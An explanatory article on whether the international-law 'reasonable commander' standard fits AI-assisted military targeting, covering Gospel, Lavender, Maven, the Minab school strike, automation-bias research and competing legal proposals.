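# Should the "reasonable commander" standard change for AI-assisted military targeting?

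## What is the "reasonable commander" standard, and how has AI entered targeting decisions?

The reasonable commander standard is the test for judging a decision to attack under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. A decision meets the standard if a competent commander, acting in good faith on the information available at the time, could have made it. Courts and lawyers developed the test for officers who worked from the reports of human staff. Some commanders now also rely on software that sifts intelligence and recommends targets faster than people can examine them, and lawyers disagree over whether the test still works for these commanders.

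### The three targeting rules

The test is a way of applying the rules of distinction, precautions in attack and proportionality. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, codifies all three. The United States and Israel are not parties to it but accept some of its rules as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

Distinction, in Articles 51 and 52, allows an attacker to target only combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or capturing it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The Lieber Institute's *The Gospel, Lavender, and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), by West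 Point law professor Michael Schmitt, says that both Israel and the United States accept that definition as customary law. A barracks normally meets the definition, but it stops doing so if the soldiers leave and a school moves in, even if a database still lists it as a barracks. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who is in doubt must presume that a place such as a school is in civilian use.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. A headquarters with months to prepare a strike may therefore have to do far more checking than a platoon under fire.

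The rule of proportionality, in Article 51(5)(b), applies even when the target is lawful. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both are forecasts, and the treaty provides no formula for weighing one against the other. Whether the harm is excessive is therefore a matter of judgment, and the standard is the judgment of a reasonable commander.

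### Where the test comes from

In the autumn of 1944, General Lothar Rendulic, retreating with German troops through northern Norway, ordered the destruction of the province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. After the war, an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried him in the Hostages case (1948). The judges accepted that, in retrospect, the evidence might well show that the destruction had served no military need. They acquitted him on that charge, though they convicted him on others, because they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". They held that a faulty conclusion was not criminal if the general had reached it by exercising judgment on all the factors and possibilities before him. The ruling concerned the destruction of property, not air strikes on civilians, but lawyers have since applied the "Rendulic rule" to targeting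 in general.

The "reasonable military commander" standard entered the law through a committee report published in 2000. After NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the prosecutor of the international criminal tribunal for that country asked the committee whether to open an investigation. In the report, the committee considered who should weigh military advantage against civilian lives. It wrote that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would be unlikely to assign the same values to each, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree either. It suggested relying on the judgment of a "reasonable military commander".

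One incident in that report, NATO's bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, bears closely on present disputes. NATO believed the building housed a Yugoslav arms agency. American intelligence officers had the wrong location for the agency, and the databases meant to catch such a mistake did not show the embassy at its current address. The committee advised against holding either the aircrew or the senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. This was advice to a prosecutor, and no court tested it.

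The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted a version of the standard in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose corps had shelled and sniped at Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was proportionate, the trial judges asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected, if that person made "reasonable use of the information available". They took a similar approach to distinction, holding that nobody may attack a person when it is unreasonable, in the attacker's circumstances and on the attacker's information, to believe that the person is a combatant.

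The wording has a subjective and an objective element. Judges put themselves in the commander's place, with the same information and time pressure (the subjective element), and then ask how a reasonable person would have acted there (the objective element). An officer who honestly believed something no competent officer would have believed therefore fails the test. An officer who left a decisive report unread very probably fails too, because the judges in *Galić* asked about the use of available information, not merely about what the accused knew. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it similarly declared that commanders have to decide on the information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time".

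The outcome of an attack therefore does not settle its legality. Civilian deaths do not prove a violation if the attacker could not reasonably have foreseen them, and a reckless attack is unlawful even if by luck it kills nobody. Two reasonable commanders with the same information may also decide differently and both act lawfully.

### Decision-support systems and the steps of a strike

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who makes the decision. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The distinction rests on who makes the final decision and has little to do with sophistication. Schmitt places the two best-known Israeli decision-support systems at the lower end of what might be called AI. Public debate has mostly been about autonomous weapons, though these are only one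 of the military uses of AI that can affect civilians, as Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) points out.

Armed forces organise targeting in different ways. A strike planned in advance goes through roughly the following steps.

1. **Objectives.** Commanders settle what the campaign is for. Current targeting software contributes little here. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, interviewed, observed that these systems do not deal with whether more and faster strikes lead to victory.
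2. **Target development.** Analysts collect satellite imagery, drone footage, intercepted calls and informants' reports, and work out what a building is or who a person is. AI has changed this step most. It combines the datasets, highlights candidates and can rank them by priority.
3. **Vetting.** In the Israeli military's description, at least one higher-level intelligence officer reviews the analyst's conclusion before it goes any further.
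4. **Planning.** A cell of operators, planners, intelligence analysts and legal advisers decides whether and how to attack. It estimates civilian harm, weighs proportionality and picks the weapon. AI has a foothold here too: senior US officials said that their system helped to choose weapons in Iran, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported.
5. **Decision and attack.** A commander approves the strike and forces carry it out, with the duty to cancel still running.
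6. **Assessment.** Staff examine what the strike did. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies here, in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

Not every attack follows this path. Soldiers taking fire from a house do not need software to know that the house has become a military objective, and a fleeting target may leave no time to use it.

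The order of the steps matters for the law because analysts mostly settle distinction at the second and third steps, and the planners and the commander later assess proportionality using the analysts' work. If a wrong label survives vetting, the estimate of civilian harm will be based on that error. The planners may then calculate correctly and still expect almost no civilians in a building full of them.

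### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Two Israeli systems brought the subject to wide attention. In November 2023, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call reported on one of them, Gospel, which deals with buildings and other objects. Their sources said its output included automatic recommendations to attack private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, had told the news site Ynet that a targeting machine produced 100 targets a day in the fighting of 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza in the past.

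In April 2024 the same outlets described Lavender, which concerns people. Six intelligence officers, all anonymous, were the sources for these claims:

- Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people.
- The military approved wide use of the lists after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found the system right about 90% of the time.
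- Officers had no duty to examine the raw intelligence behind a name. Some spent about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

An error rate of 10% across 37,000 names would mean that about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. This figure is only illustrative because nobody outside the military has published the sample, and the military did not attack everyone on the list.

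The Israeli military had acknowledged using Gospel in 2021, but it rejected the account of Lavender. It told the Guardian that some of the claims were "baseless in fact" and that others were based on a misreading of its directives and the law. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. It says the database cannot predict who is a militant and is not a list of people approved for attack. Gospel, it says, only points analysts to objects that might qualify as military objectives. An analyst then assesses each suggestion under a standing procedure and may reject it, a senior officer reviews the result, and a planning cell takes over. Neither system estimates civilian harm.

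The two accounts contradict each other on some points, such as whether the military used a system that makes predictions by scoring people by likelihood or a plain database. On other points they could both be true. Schmitt writes that analysts can apparently open the raw intelligence behind a Gospel suggestion, whereas the officers who spoke to +972 complained about what reviewers of Lavender's output had to do. A written procedure also shows little about how people followed it at the height of a war. Schmitt says he has no first-hand knowledge of how the military used the systems. Both his article and the critics' legal verdicts on Gaza therefore rest on disputed facts.

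### Maven and the pace of the Iran war

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges intelligence and supports targeting. US forces used it as early as 2019, in the operation that killed Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson cited by Just Security. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

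When the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven was at the centre of the campaign. The figures in circulation are these:

| Period | Reported scale |
|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 targets |
| 96 hours | More than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets |
| First month | 13,000 targets |

O'Connor gives the figures for the first day and the first month. The middle figure is the best supported, because the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer gave it in a sworn declaration, filed in June in a lawsuit against Elon Musk's company xAI. The officer stated that a government version of xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to the work inside Maven. Just Security reports that the first-day total is about ten times what the military could process before it had Maven.

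A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel, and some of the target files were years old when the war began, so this average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target. It does suggest that the opening assault left little time to recheck targets. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, presented speed as the purpose of the AI tools, saying they let leaders make smarter decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

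There is little public evidence on Maven's accuracy. In early tests it identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its score fell to 30% in snow. Those figures, which Just Security also reports, come from an early version and are weak evidence of how accurate the version in use in 2026 is.

### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media report that 168 children and 14 adults died. A legal analysis at Just Security notes that the school shares a block with Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) navy buildings, which are a lawful target.

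The evidence points to an American strike, though President Trump said in March that he believed Iran was responsible, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Within two weeks, a US official and a person familiar with the targeting told The Washington Post (2026) that the initial investigation indicated an American strike, probably the result of an intelligence error. Le Poidevin (2026) reports in *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* that a United Nations fact-finding mission found in September reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was behind the strike and that it was a war crime. The mission based this on the duty to verify in Article 57, concluding that the United States had not taken every feasible step to check what the building was, a lapse that it said "went beyond mere negligence".

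*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of the cause, which officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review gave to Bloomberg. American databases had listed the whole compound as a military site for years. Satellite images suggest that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, so the people who assembled the strike never saw the remarks. Cuts had reduced Central Command's team for limiting civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team looked at the site before launch.

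The compound was then entered into Maven with other candidates and came out as a recommended target for the first day. The officials said some personnel relied too heavily on the software and expected it to flag outdated records or contradictions, although it is unclear why they thought it would. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already caught some anomalies.

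Other reports only partly fit this account. In March, sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* denied that AI was responsible. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* reports that three sources later told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did carry warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people ignored them for "expediency". The difference matters under the reasonable commander standard because staff who overrode an alert had the crucial information in front of them, while staff who waited for an alert that never came were mistaken about their tools. Some staff may have done one and some the other.

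No public official finding so far establishes that AI played a causal role at Minab. Anonymous officials allege that people relied too much on Maven, which is different from saying that Maven mistook a school for a base. Present evidence suggests that the false label came from records people had failed to update, and that the software passed it on. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts think an automatic check against public sources such as Google Maps might have caught the error.

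The Pentagon's report could settle the point. Investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April, and an official quoted by Egypt Independent attributed the delay since then to long-standing failures that needed further examination. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections. The report was still unpublished on 26 November.

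## Does the existing standard already cover commanders who rely on AI?

Military lawyers, the Red Cross and academic critics broadly agree that the reasonable commander standard applies to an officer who uses AI, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Some think careless reliance on software already violates the standard, while others would keep the standard but specify what human judgment must involve. A third group focuses instead on the institution that supplied the target or on how software may change the way lawyers read the rules.

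### The case that existing law is enough

In his Lieber Institute article on Gospel and Lavender, Schmitt defends the existing standard by arguing that the two systems only supply information. Analysts determine whether a building or person qualifies as a target, and commanders decide whether to attack. He therefore sees nothing inherently unlawful in the systems. Soldiers can misuse them, as they can misuse any weapon, but the legal test is still whether the attacker had reasonable grounds to believe that the target was lawful.

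He also argues that such software can help a commander meet the test. Overlooked or misrouted intelligence contributes to targeting errors, and a system that gathers everything on file about a building makes staff less likely to miss the decisive report. Schmitt accepts that this benefit depends on how reliable the process behind the output is. According to the officials' account of Minab, the analyst's remarks never reached the main database, so software that drew on that database could not have retrieved them.

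Critics point to the reported 20-second reviews of Lavender's output. Schmitt replies that this review was one step among several, and that the time an analyst needs depends on the target. Analysts can verify a rocket launcher very quickly, but need far more effort to verify a person who is suspected of taking part in hostilities but isn't fighting at that moment. This distinction also supports the critics, because most of the people in a database like Lavender would be of the second kind, and twenty seconds would be hard to defend unless somebody did the real verification at another step. Schmitt calls reports that staff accepted whatever the systems produced "especially troubling". He attributes such conduct to laziness, incompetence or undue trust in machines, and notes that armies had similar failures long before AI. In his view, existing law already covers it, and the state remains responsible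 even when its soldiers exceed their authority.

The Israeli legal scholar Tal Mimran defends the military's process on similar grounds. Legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "target room", and only a commander can make the final decision to use force. But he wants commanders to know what data a system uses, how it weights them and where it is vulnerable, and he suggests using simulations to teach them to spot anomalies. He also concedes that a system nobody can explain may hinder an investigation after a bad strike.

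In the Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* (2026), Captain Megan Ezekannagha, a law student and artillery officer in the Texas Army National Guard, argues that the existing rules already demand more of commanders who have AI tools for counterfire (attacks on enemy artillery). The US military's Law of War Manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them, and she argues that software such as Maven changes what is "available". If a staff once needed hours to collate the reports on a gun position and can now do it in minutes, a commander who ignores the result has ignored available information. She writes that to comply with the rule, commanders must also learn how their systems work and fit them into their procedures.

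The manual also supports Ezekannagha's view that the rules need no rewriting. Its precautions include checking locations against no-strike lists and reviewing previously approved targets at reasonable intervals, for example to see whether enemy forces still use the object. These precautions cover an outdated file like the one reported at Minab. Ezekannagha recommends that units check their databases on a schedule, name a person responsible for each system and set out who may change the figures it uses to estimate civilian harm. She also argues that if operators cannot edit or override a fire command, the system is in effect making the legal determination, even if a human formally authorises the attack.

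However, she warns that when units build their proportionality rules into software settings and then neglect the settings, the result can be "systemic noncompliance, even where individual commanders act in good faith". This is a weakness in the position, because a test of one commander's judgment is poorly suited to a failure in which every officer may have acted reasonably on a file that looked sound.

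A second difficulty is that lawyers judge what is reasonable partly by what competent officers normally do. If most officers approve AI recommendations after a glance, doing so starts to look reasonable. Defenders of the standard can correctly answer that a common practice may still be unreasonable, but then something other than common practice has to establish how much scrutiny is enough.

### Setting conditions for human judgment

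The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to assist victims of war and promote international humanitarian law, has tried to spell out what the law requires of commanders who rely on AI. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, rests on the premise that the law binds people, not machines, so a person must determine whether an attack is lawful. Software may inform that decision, but if an officer attacks solely because of its output, nobody has determined whether the attack is lawful, even if the output is correct.

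The organisation therefore says that AI output must never be the sole basis for a legal assessment, and that users must check it against all other intelligence reasonably available. An annex makes 16 preliminary recommendations, including that developers build interfaces that let users challenge an output, and retest a system after any change that alters its function. It also recommends that armed forces train users to recognise automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and suspend a system that proves unreliable until they have fixed it. They should also preserve "tactical patience", if necessary by slowing some decisions down.

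None of this means the ICRC opposes decision-support systems, which it says could reduce civilian harm if armed forces use them carefully. But its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) says that new military technologies in general, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians. The ICRC wants a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. For decision-support systems, it has so far made recommendations, while leaving room for new legal instruments where necessary, and it has not proposed replacing the reasonable commander standard.

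Someone who shares Schmitt's view could reply that the central recommendation merely restates the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It largely does, though a restatement can still help an officer who has to apply the duty. Deciding what counts as another source is a harder problem. An officer who compares Maven's recommendation with the database behind it has consulted the same record twice. The check helps only if the second source has a separate origin, such as a new image of the site.

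Jessica Dorsey, an international lawyer who studies military AI, focuses on how the person who approves a strike reasons. She argues that armed forces have drifted towards treating proportionality as arithmetic, although the rule has no formula. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a US commander had to seek higher-level approval. It was sometimes zero and reportedly thirty in some operations. The Pentagon had dropped these values from its doctrine by 2018.

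The cut-off was meant only to determine who could approve a strike, not how many deaths were lawful. Dorsey argues that it still shaped the legal judgment through anchoring, the tendency to reason from the first figure one sees. Suppose the cut-off is ten and planners expect a strike on a courier to kill eight civilians. The commander should consider whether striking at a different hour or with a smaller weapon would spare them, and then whether any remaining harm would be excessive relative to the military advantage of striking one courier. The cut-off helps answer neither question, but because eight is below ten, the strike may seem already approved. Decision-support software could make this worse by producing such figures faster and making them look precise. It may also present a shortlist of targets without showing what it left out.

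Numbers are still useful. A cut-off sends the gravest cases to a more senior officer, and a written estimate gives that officer something to check. Without figures, commanders would still weigh deaths against military advantage, but probably less consistently and with less of a record. Dorsey also traces the reliance on numbers back to the US military's statistical scoring of villages in Vietnam, long before AI targeting, so it is hard to say how much AI adds. Her argument is strongest against systems that forecast casualties or rank targets, and the Israeli military says neither Gospel nor Lavender forecasts casualties. She also keeps the reasonable commander standard. Her remedies include pauses for legal deliberation, training on past cases and a comparison of expected with actual harm after strikes.

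An article published in 2026 by The Cove, the Australian Army's forum for professional discussion, turns conditions of this sort into drills. It describes a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47 from an ally's system, with a confidence score of 0.94 and ninety seconds to decide. The commander has to ask whether the ally's standard or Australia's applies, because published Australian doctrine does not settle the matter. The article says the reasonable commander test still governs the decision and offers five draft procedures for units to try:

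- The operator states the recommendation, the confidence score, the model and the origin of its data, and the commander acknowledges each one before authorising the strike.
- Staff flag a target if the training data came from a partner or an unknown source, or if the model has recently changed. The flag does not stop the strike, but it changes what staff must document and when they must review the case.
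- A second officer has to approve strikes above a set threshold, such as a given probability of civilian harm.
- The legal officer puts five questions to the commander, the first being whether the target is lawful on the verification they hold independently of the AI.
- After the strike, the unit records the model, its confidence score and the evidence that staff used for verification, so that higher headquarters can compare cases.

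Some of these would help more than others. Repeating a score of 0.94 proves that the commander heard it, but doesn't help establish whether a building is still a barracks. The legal officer's first question is much better, because an honest "no" reveals that the decision rests on software alone. But the lawyer in the scenario has thirty seconds, which leaves six for each question. The script suits a strike planned days ahead far better than the emergency it was written for.

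### A duty on the intelligence agency

Placing conditions on the commander achieves little if the intelligence error was made months earlier. In November 2019, an Israeli air strike in Deir al-Balah, Gaza, killed a family of eight. The military had listed the site as an Islamic Jihad target and never reviewed that label or checked the area for civilians. Lubin (2022) opens *The Reasonable Intelligence Agency* with this case and argues that the law focuses on the wrong person, because commanders are too far from the production of intelligence to police it. A review that considers only what the commander knew will therefore clear many strikes that better work by analysts would have prevented.

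Lubin would add a duty of care that falls on the institution. Reviewers would examine whether the state's intelligence services did everything they could to verify the target, and would expect more when there was time to prepare. As evidence, they would consider the quality of verification, including whether analysts relied on a single source and whether anyone argued the opposite case. Lubin suggests a presumption, which the state could rebut, that neither aerial surveillance nor intercepted signals are enough on their own. Reviewers would also consider the quality of the records and the state's willingness to disclose them.

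Lubin's discussion of a July 2014 strike on a Gaza beach, which killed four children aged 9 to 11, shows the difference this would make. Israel's military closed its investigation without legal proceedings and said that those involved could not have identified the figures as children from aerial surveillance. Lubin, however, concludes from this that if the cameras could not tell a child from a fighter, they could not serve as the only means of verification. An agency that adopts an AI tool would likewise have to know the tool's limits and make up for them by other means.

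A breach would oblige the state to compensate the victims, whether or not anyone had committed a crime. Some states now make condolence payments, but voluntarily and without accepting legal responsibility. Lubin would start with military guidelines, court rulings and expert guidance on Article 57, and does not think the change needs a new treaty.

One could object that the duty already exists, since Article 57 binds planners as well as commanders, and a state answers for its intelligence officers as it does for its soldiers. Lubin responds that the article creates few concrete obligations about how a state organises its intelligence work, and the Deir al-Balah case lends him some support. Secrecy is the more serious obstacle, because IHL does not require a state to publish how it gathered or checked its intelligence, so victims would seldom have the records they need to prove carelessness.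 Lubin would let reviewers draw conclusions against a state that refuses to disclose those records.

### Whether software will make the law more objective

The law's content may also change without anyone deciding to amend it. Vestner (2024) notes in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* that targeting law uses open terms and gives commanders a wide margin in applying them, while a computer needs explicit parameters. Someone therefore has to turn the open terms into data and code before software can help with a legal judgment. Vestner argues that this makes the targeting process more mechanical, and that the law itself will plausibly become more objective as a result.

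For example, a school is presumed civilian in case of doubt, but officers never have to state how much doubt triggers the presumption. A programmer who wants the system to flag doubtful cases has to choose a level, say 10%. If another army chose 5%, a court could compare the two, and the vague rule would then have something like a numerical threshold. Ezekannagha describes procedures that are already a step in this direction, with systems that include parameters for estimating civilian harm and limits from the rules of engagement.

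Vestner's prediction is more convincing about how officers will apply the standard than about what the standard legally requires. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that the law requires it, and a classified setting in one army's system is poor evidence of either the practice or the belief. Lubin makes a related point about intelligence work, where secrecy keeps custom from developing. A setting may also reflect a policy that differs from the law, as the casualty cut-off did. Dorsey would regard the development Vestner predicts as a loss, since a number would replace judgment.

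### Guiding attacks and judging them afterwards

In *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict* (2025), Nasu distinguishes two uses of targeting law, which helps to show how much of this is disagreement about substance. Armed forces apply the law in advance, as guidance that training and supervision turn into habit. Courts, claims commissions and fact-finding missions apply it afterwards to decide whether someone broke it, usually without the information the commander had.

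The proposals offer similar practical guidance. For example, when a target list contains an old entry and the attack is still weeks away, Schmitt wants trained analysts who do not let the system replace their own work, Ezekannagha wants regular checks of the database, the ICRC wants information from other sources, and Lubin wants corroboration and some internal dissent. A legal adviser could follow all of this advice at once. In practice, the proposals differ mainly on speed. The ICRC would sometimes deliberately slow decisions, whereas Ezekannagha thinks well-prepared units can be both fast and lawful.

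Nasu and Lubin disagree much more about how to review a commander's decision after an error. Nasu wants reviewers to defer to military judgment when they lack expertise or information, and to concentrate on cases where verifiable evidence establishes that the target could not have been a military objective or that nothing could have justified the civilian deaths. In Nasu's view, reviewers should not shift the burden of proof by demanding operational information from the government, or turn one army's good practices into a test for every army. A unit that skips one of the Australian drills would therefore not break the law merely by skipping it. Lubin would count missing records and a refusal to disclose against the state. The disagreement matters more with AI because the government usually holds most of the evidence about how a targeting system performed.

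Nasu and Lubin both draw on a claims commission's ruling about the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia. Eritrea sent four sorties against Mekele airfield, but two of them dropped cluster munitions on a civilian neighbourhood. The commission could not establish the cause, and recognised that it might have been a computer programming error or inaccurate targeting data. It still found "a lack of essential care", made worse by Eritrea's failure to prevent a recurrence. Nasu concludes that repeated, uncorrected errors can be evidence of inadequate precautions. Lubin emphasises that the commission drew adverse inferences when Eritrea withheld information.

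The ruling suggests that reviewers can sometimes find a violation without understanding the faulty system. If an army's software kept producing wrong targets and nobody repaired it, the pattern could be enough. A single wrong strike shows no such pattern, and Nasu warns that technical errors in AI may never be adjudicated. Minab is easier to review in one respect, because reviewers could use public satellite images and the school's own website to assess what the building was without access to Maven.

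## When is it reasonable to rely on an AI recommendation, or to do without one?

Whether a commander relied reasonably on software depends partly on how often the software is wrong and how well people notice its errors. Researchers have begun to study the second factor with military participants, but very little of the evidence comes from serving officers, let alone officers at war.

### How people respond to machine advice

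Automation bias takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or may fail to act because the machine raised no alarm.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested the first form with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Participants then received advice, which was randomly right or wrong and attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Those who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% among people with some background in AI and fell to 16% among those with the most. A little knowledge may therefore make people too trusting, though the differences are modest and some of those who switched were right to do so.

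In May 2025 the researchers ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer for themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only the trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. The cadets switched more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6%).

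Both groups rejected correct advice far more often, in about 45% of trials. The researchers acknowledge that this is a loose measure of distrust in the machine, because people may keep their first answer out of confidence in themselves. The participants were also cadets earning a little course credit, not commanders, and the design could not capture the second form of automation bias, in which people miss a problem because they expect the system to alert them and it doesn't. Officials described this error at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated records.

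A study published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) also found more distrust than deference. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias but stress that this is a single study.

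These results give some support to Michael Schmitt, who warns in his Lieber Institute article that analysts may discount what a system shows them and trust too much in their own experience. He thinks commanders are particularly unlikely to defer entirely to machines, and that their scepticism could endanger civilians. For example, Kahn and colleagues recount that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after the crew rejected their combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. Horowitz and Kahn describe the opposite failure in two accidents that killed three people in 2003, when errors by the Patriot missile system combined with an established practice of leaving it on automatic settings.

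Studies outside the military are just as mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and evidence of the bias was much weaker where experts did tasks from their own jobs. Task difficulty seems to matter too. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI had got 76 of 122 questions wrong, and participants who saw its answers to those 76 adopted the wrong answer more often than not. An armed force therefore has to measure how its own staff perform with its own system, rather than presume that every officer defers to software or that professional training prevents such deference.

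It also has to test whole teams. Schmitt's defence of short reviews depends on later steps catching what earlier ones missed. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* describes flight crews who received wrong automated cues. By following the cues, they made mistakes more often than crews with paper checklists did, and they talked to each other less before deciding. If targeting staff behave the same way, having four people sign a file may provide much less scrutiny than four separate checks would.

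Anchoring and loss of skill can gradually weaken a commander's judgment. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, also expects anchoring from a system's early casualty estimates. Officers who keep following recommendations lose skill because they get less practice at forming their own judgments. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, draws on earlier work to argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop watching for the rare failure.

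According to research reviewed in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), confidence scores do not reliably improve people's judgment of when to trust a machine, and can make over-reliance worse. Having people make an initial decision before they see the machine's advice can reduce over-reliance. In a targeting cell, for example, an analyst could assess a building from recent images before opening the system's recommendation.

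### A hypothetical screening system

Even an attentive reviewer may be given a list on which most people are not fighters. Suppose a system screens 10,000 adults, of whom 500 are fighters, and flags 90% of the fighters and 5% of everyone else. Of the 925 people flagged, 450 would be fighters and 475 would not.

The system's maker could still truthfully call it almost 95% accurate, because it classifies 9,475 of the 10,000 people correctly. The list is poor because civilians outnumber fighters by 19 to one, so a small error rate among civilians adds more names than a high success rate among fighters. If 2,500 of the 10,000 were fighters, the same system would flag 2,250 fighters and 375 civilians, and about 86% of its flags would be right.

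Now add human reviewers to the original case, and assume generously that they never reject a correct flag.

| False flags that reviewers catch | Fighters left on the list | Civilians left on the list | Civilian share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 20% | 450 | 380 | 46% |

Neither catch rate comes from a real army. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of a legal task, people relied on some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. Reviewers can probably check a legal requirement against a case file more easily than they can check whether a stranger belongs to an armed group.

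The time available for review also matters. At 20 seconds each, which is how long some officers reportedly spent on names from Lavender, reviewing all 925 flags takes about five hours. At 30 minutes each, it takes about 460 hours, or just under five days for ten analysts working ten hours a day. The longer review is worthwhile only if the analysts have other evidence to examine, because half an hour spent on the data that produced a mistaken flag may achieve little.

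Before relying on a flag, a commander would therefore need to know what share of the system's flags had proved correct among people like those it is now screening, and how testers determined which flags were correct. The commander would also need to know how many false flags reviewers usually catch and what independent evidence they use. An overall accuracy score provides none of this information, and it can change with conditions, as early tests of Maven in snow showed.

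The law does not set a percentage for how certain a commander must be about a target. But Article 50 of Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who is in doubt about a person to treat that person as a civilian. In the hypothetical case, if the commander knows only that the system flagged someone, that person is more likely to be a civilian than a fighter, and no reasonable commander could attack on that basis. The decision is harder after good review, when about one person in six on the remaining list is still a civilian. The commander would have to examine the evidence on each person and not treat the list's average as proof.

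According to Just Security, a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would require evidence that AI systems for the use of force err no more often than trained human operators. That is a sensible minimum as long as testers count wrongly flagged civilians separately from missed fighters, because a single combined rate could hide the problem in the example.

### Precautions before a reviewer sees the name

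Much of what decides the number of false flags happens before anyone reviews them. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, breaks verification into stages and argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies to all of them:

1. The force decides which class of people or objects it may lawfully attack, such as active members of an armed group.
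2. It chooses a method for deciding who belongs to that class. Soldiers might judge on the spot, analysts might work through files, or software might propose names for analysts to check.
3. It chooses the features to look for. Some are the very facts that make a person a lawful target, such as transporting munitions for the group. Others are proxies, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, both of which media reports attribute to Israel's system.
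4. The software applies the features, and a person accepts or rejects each result.
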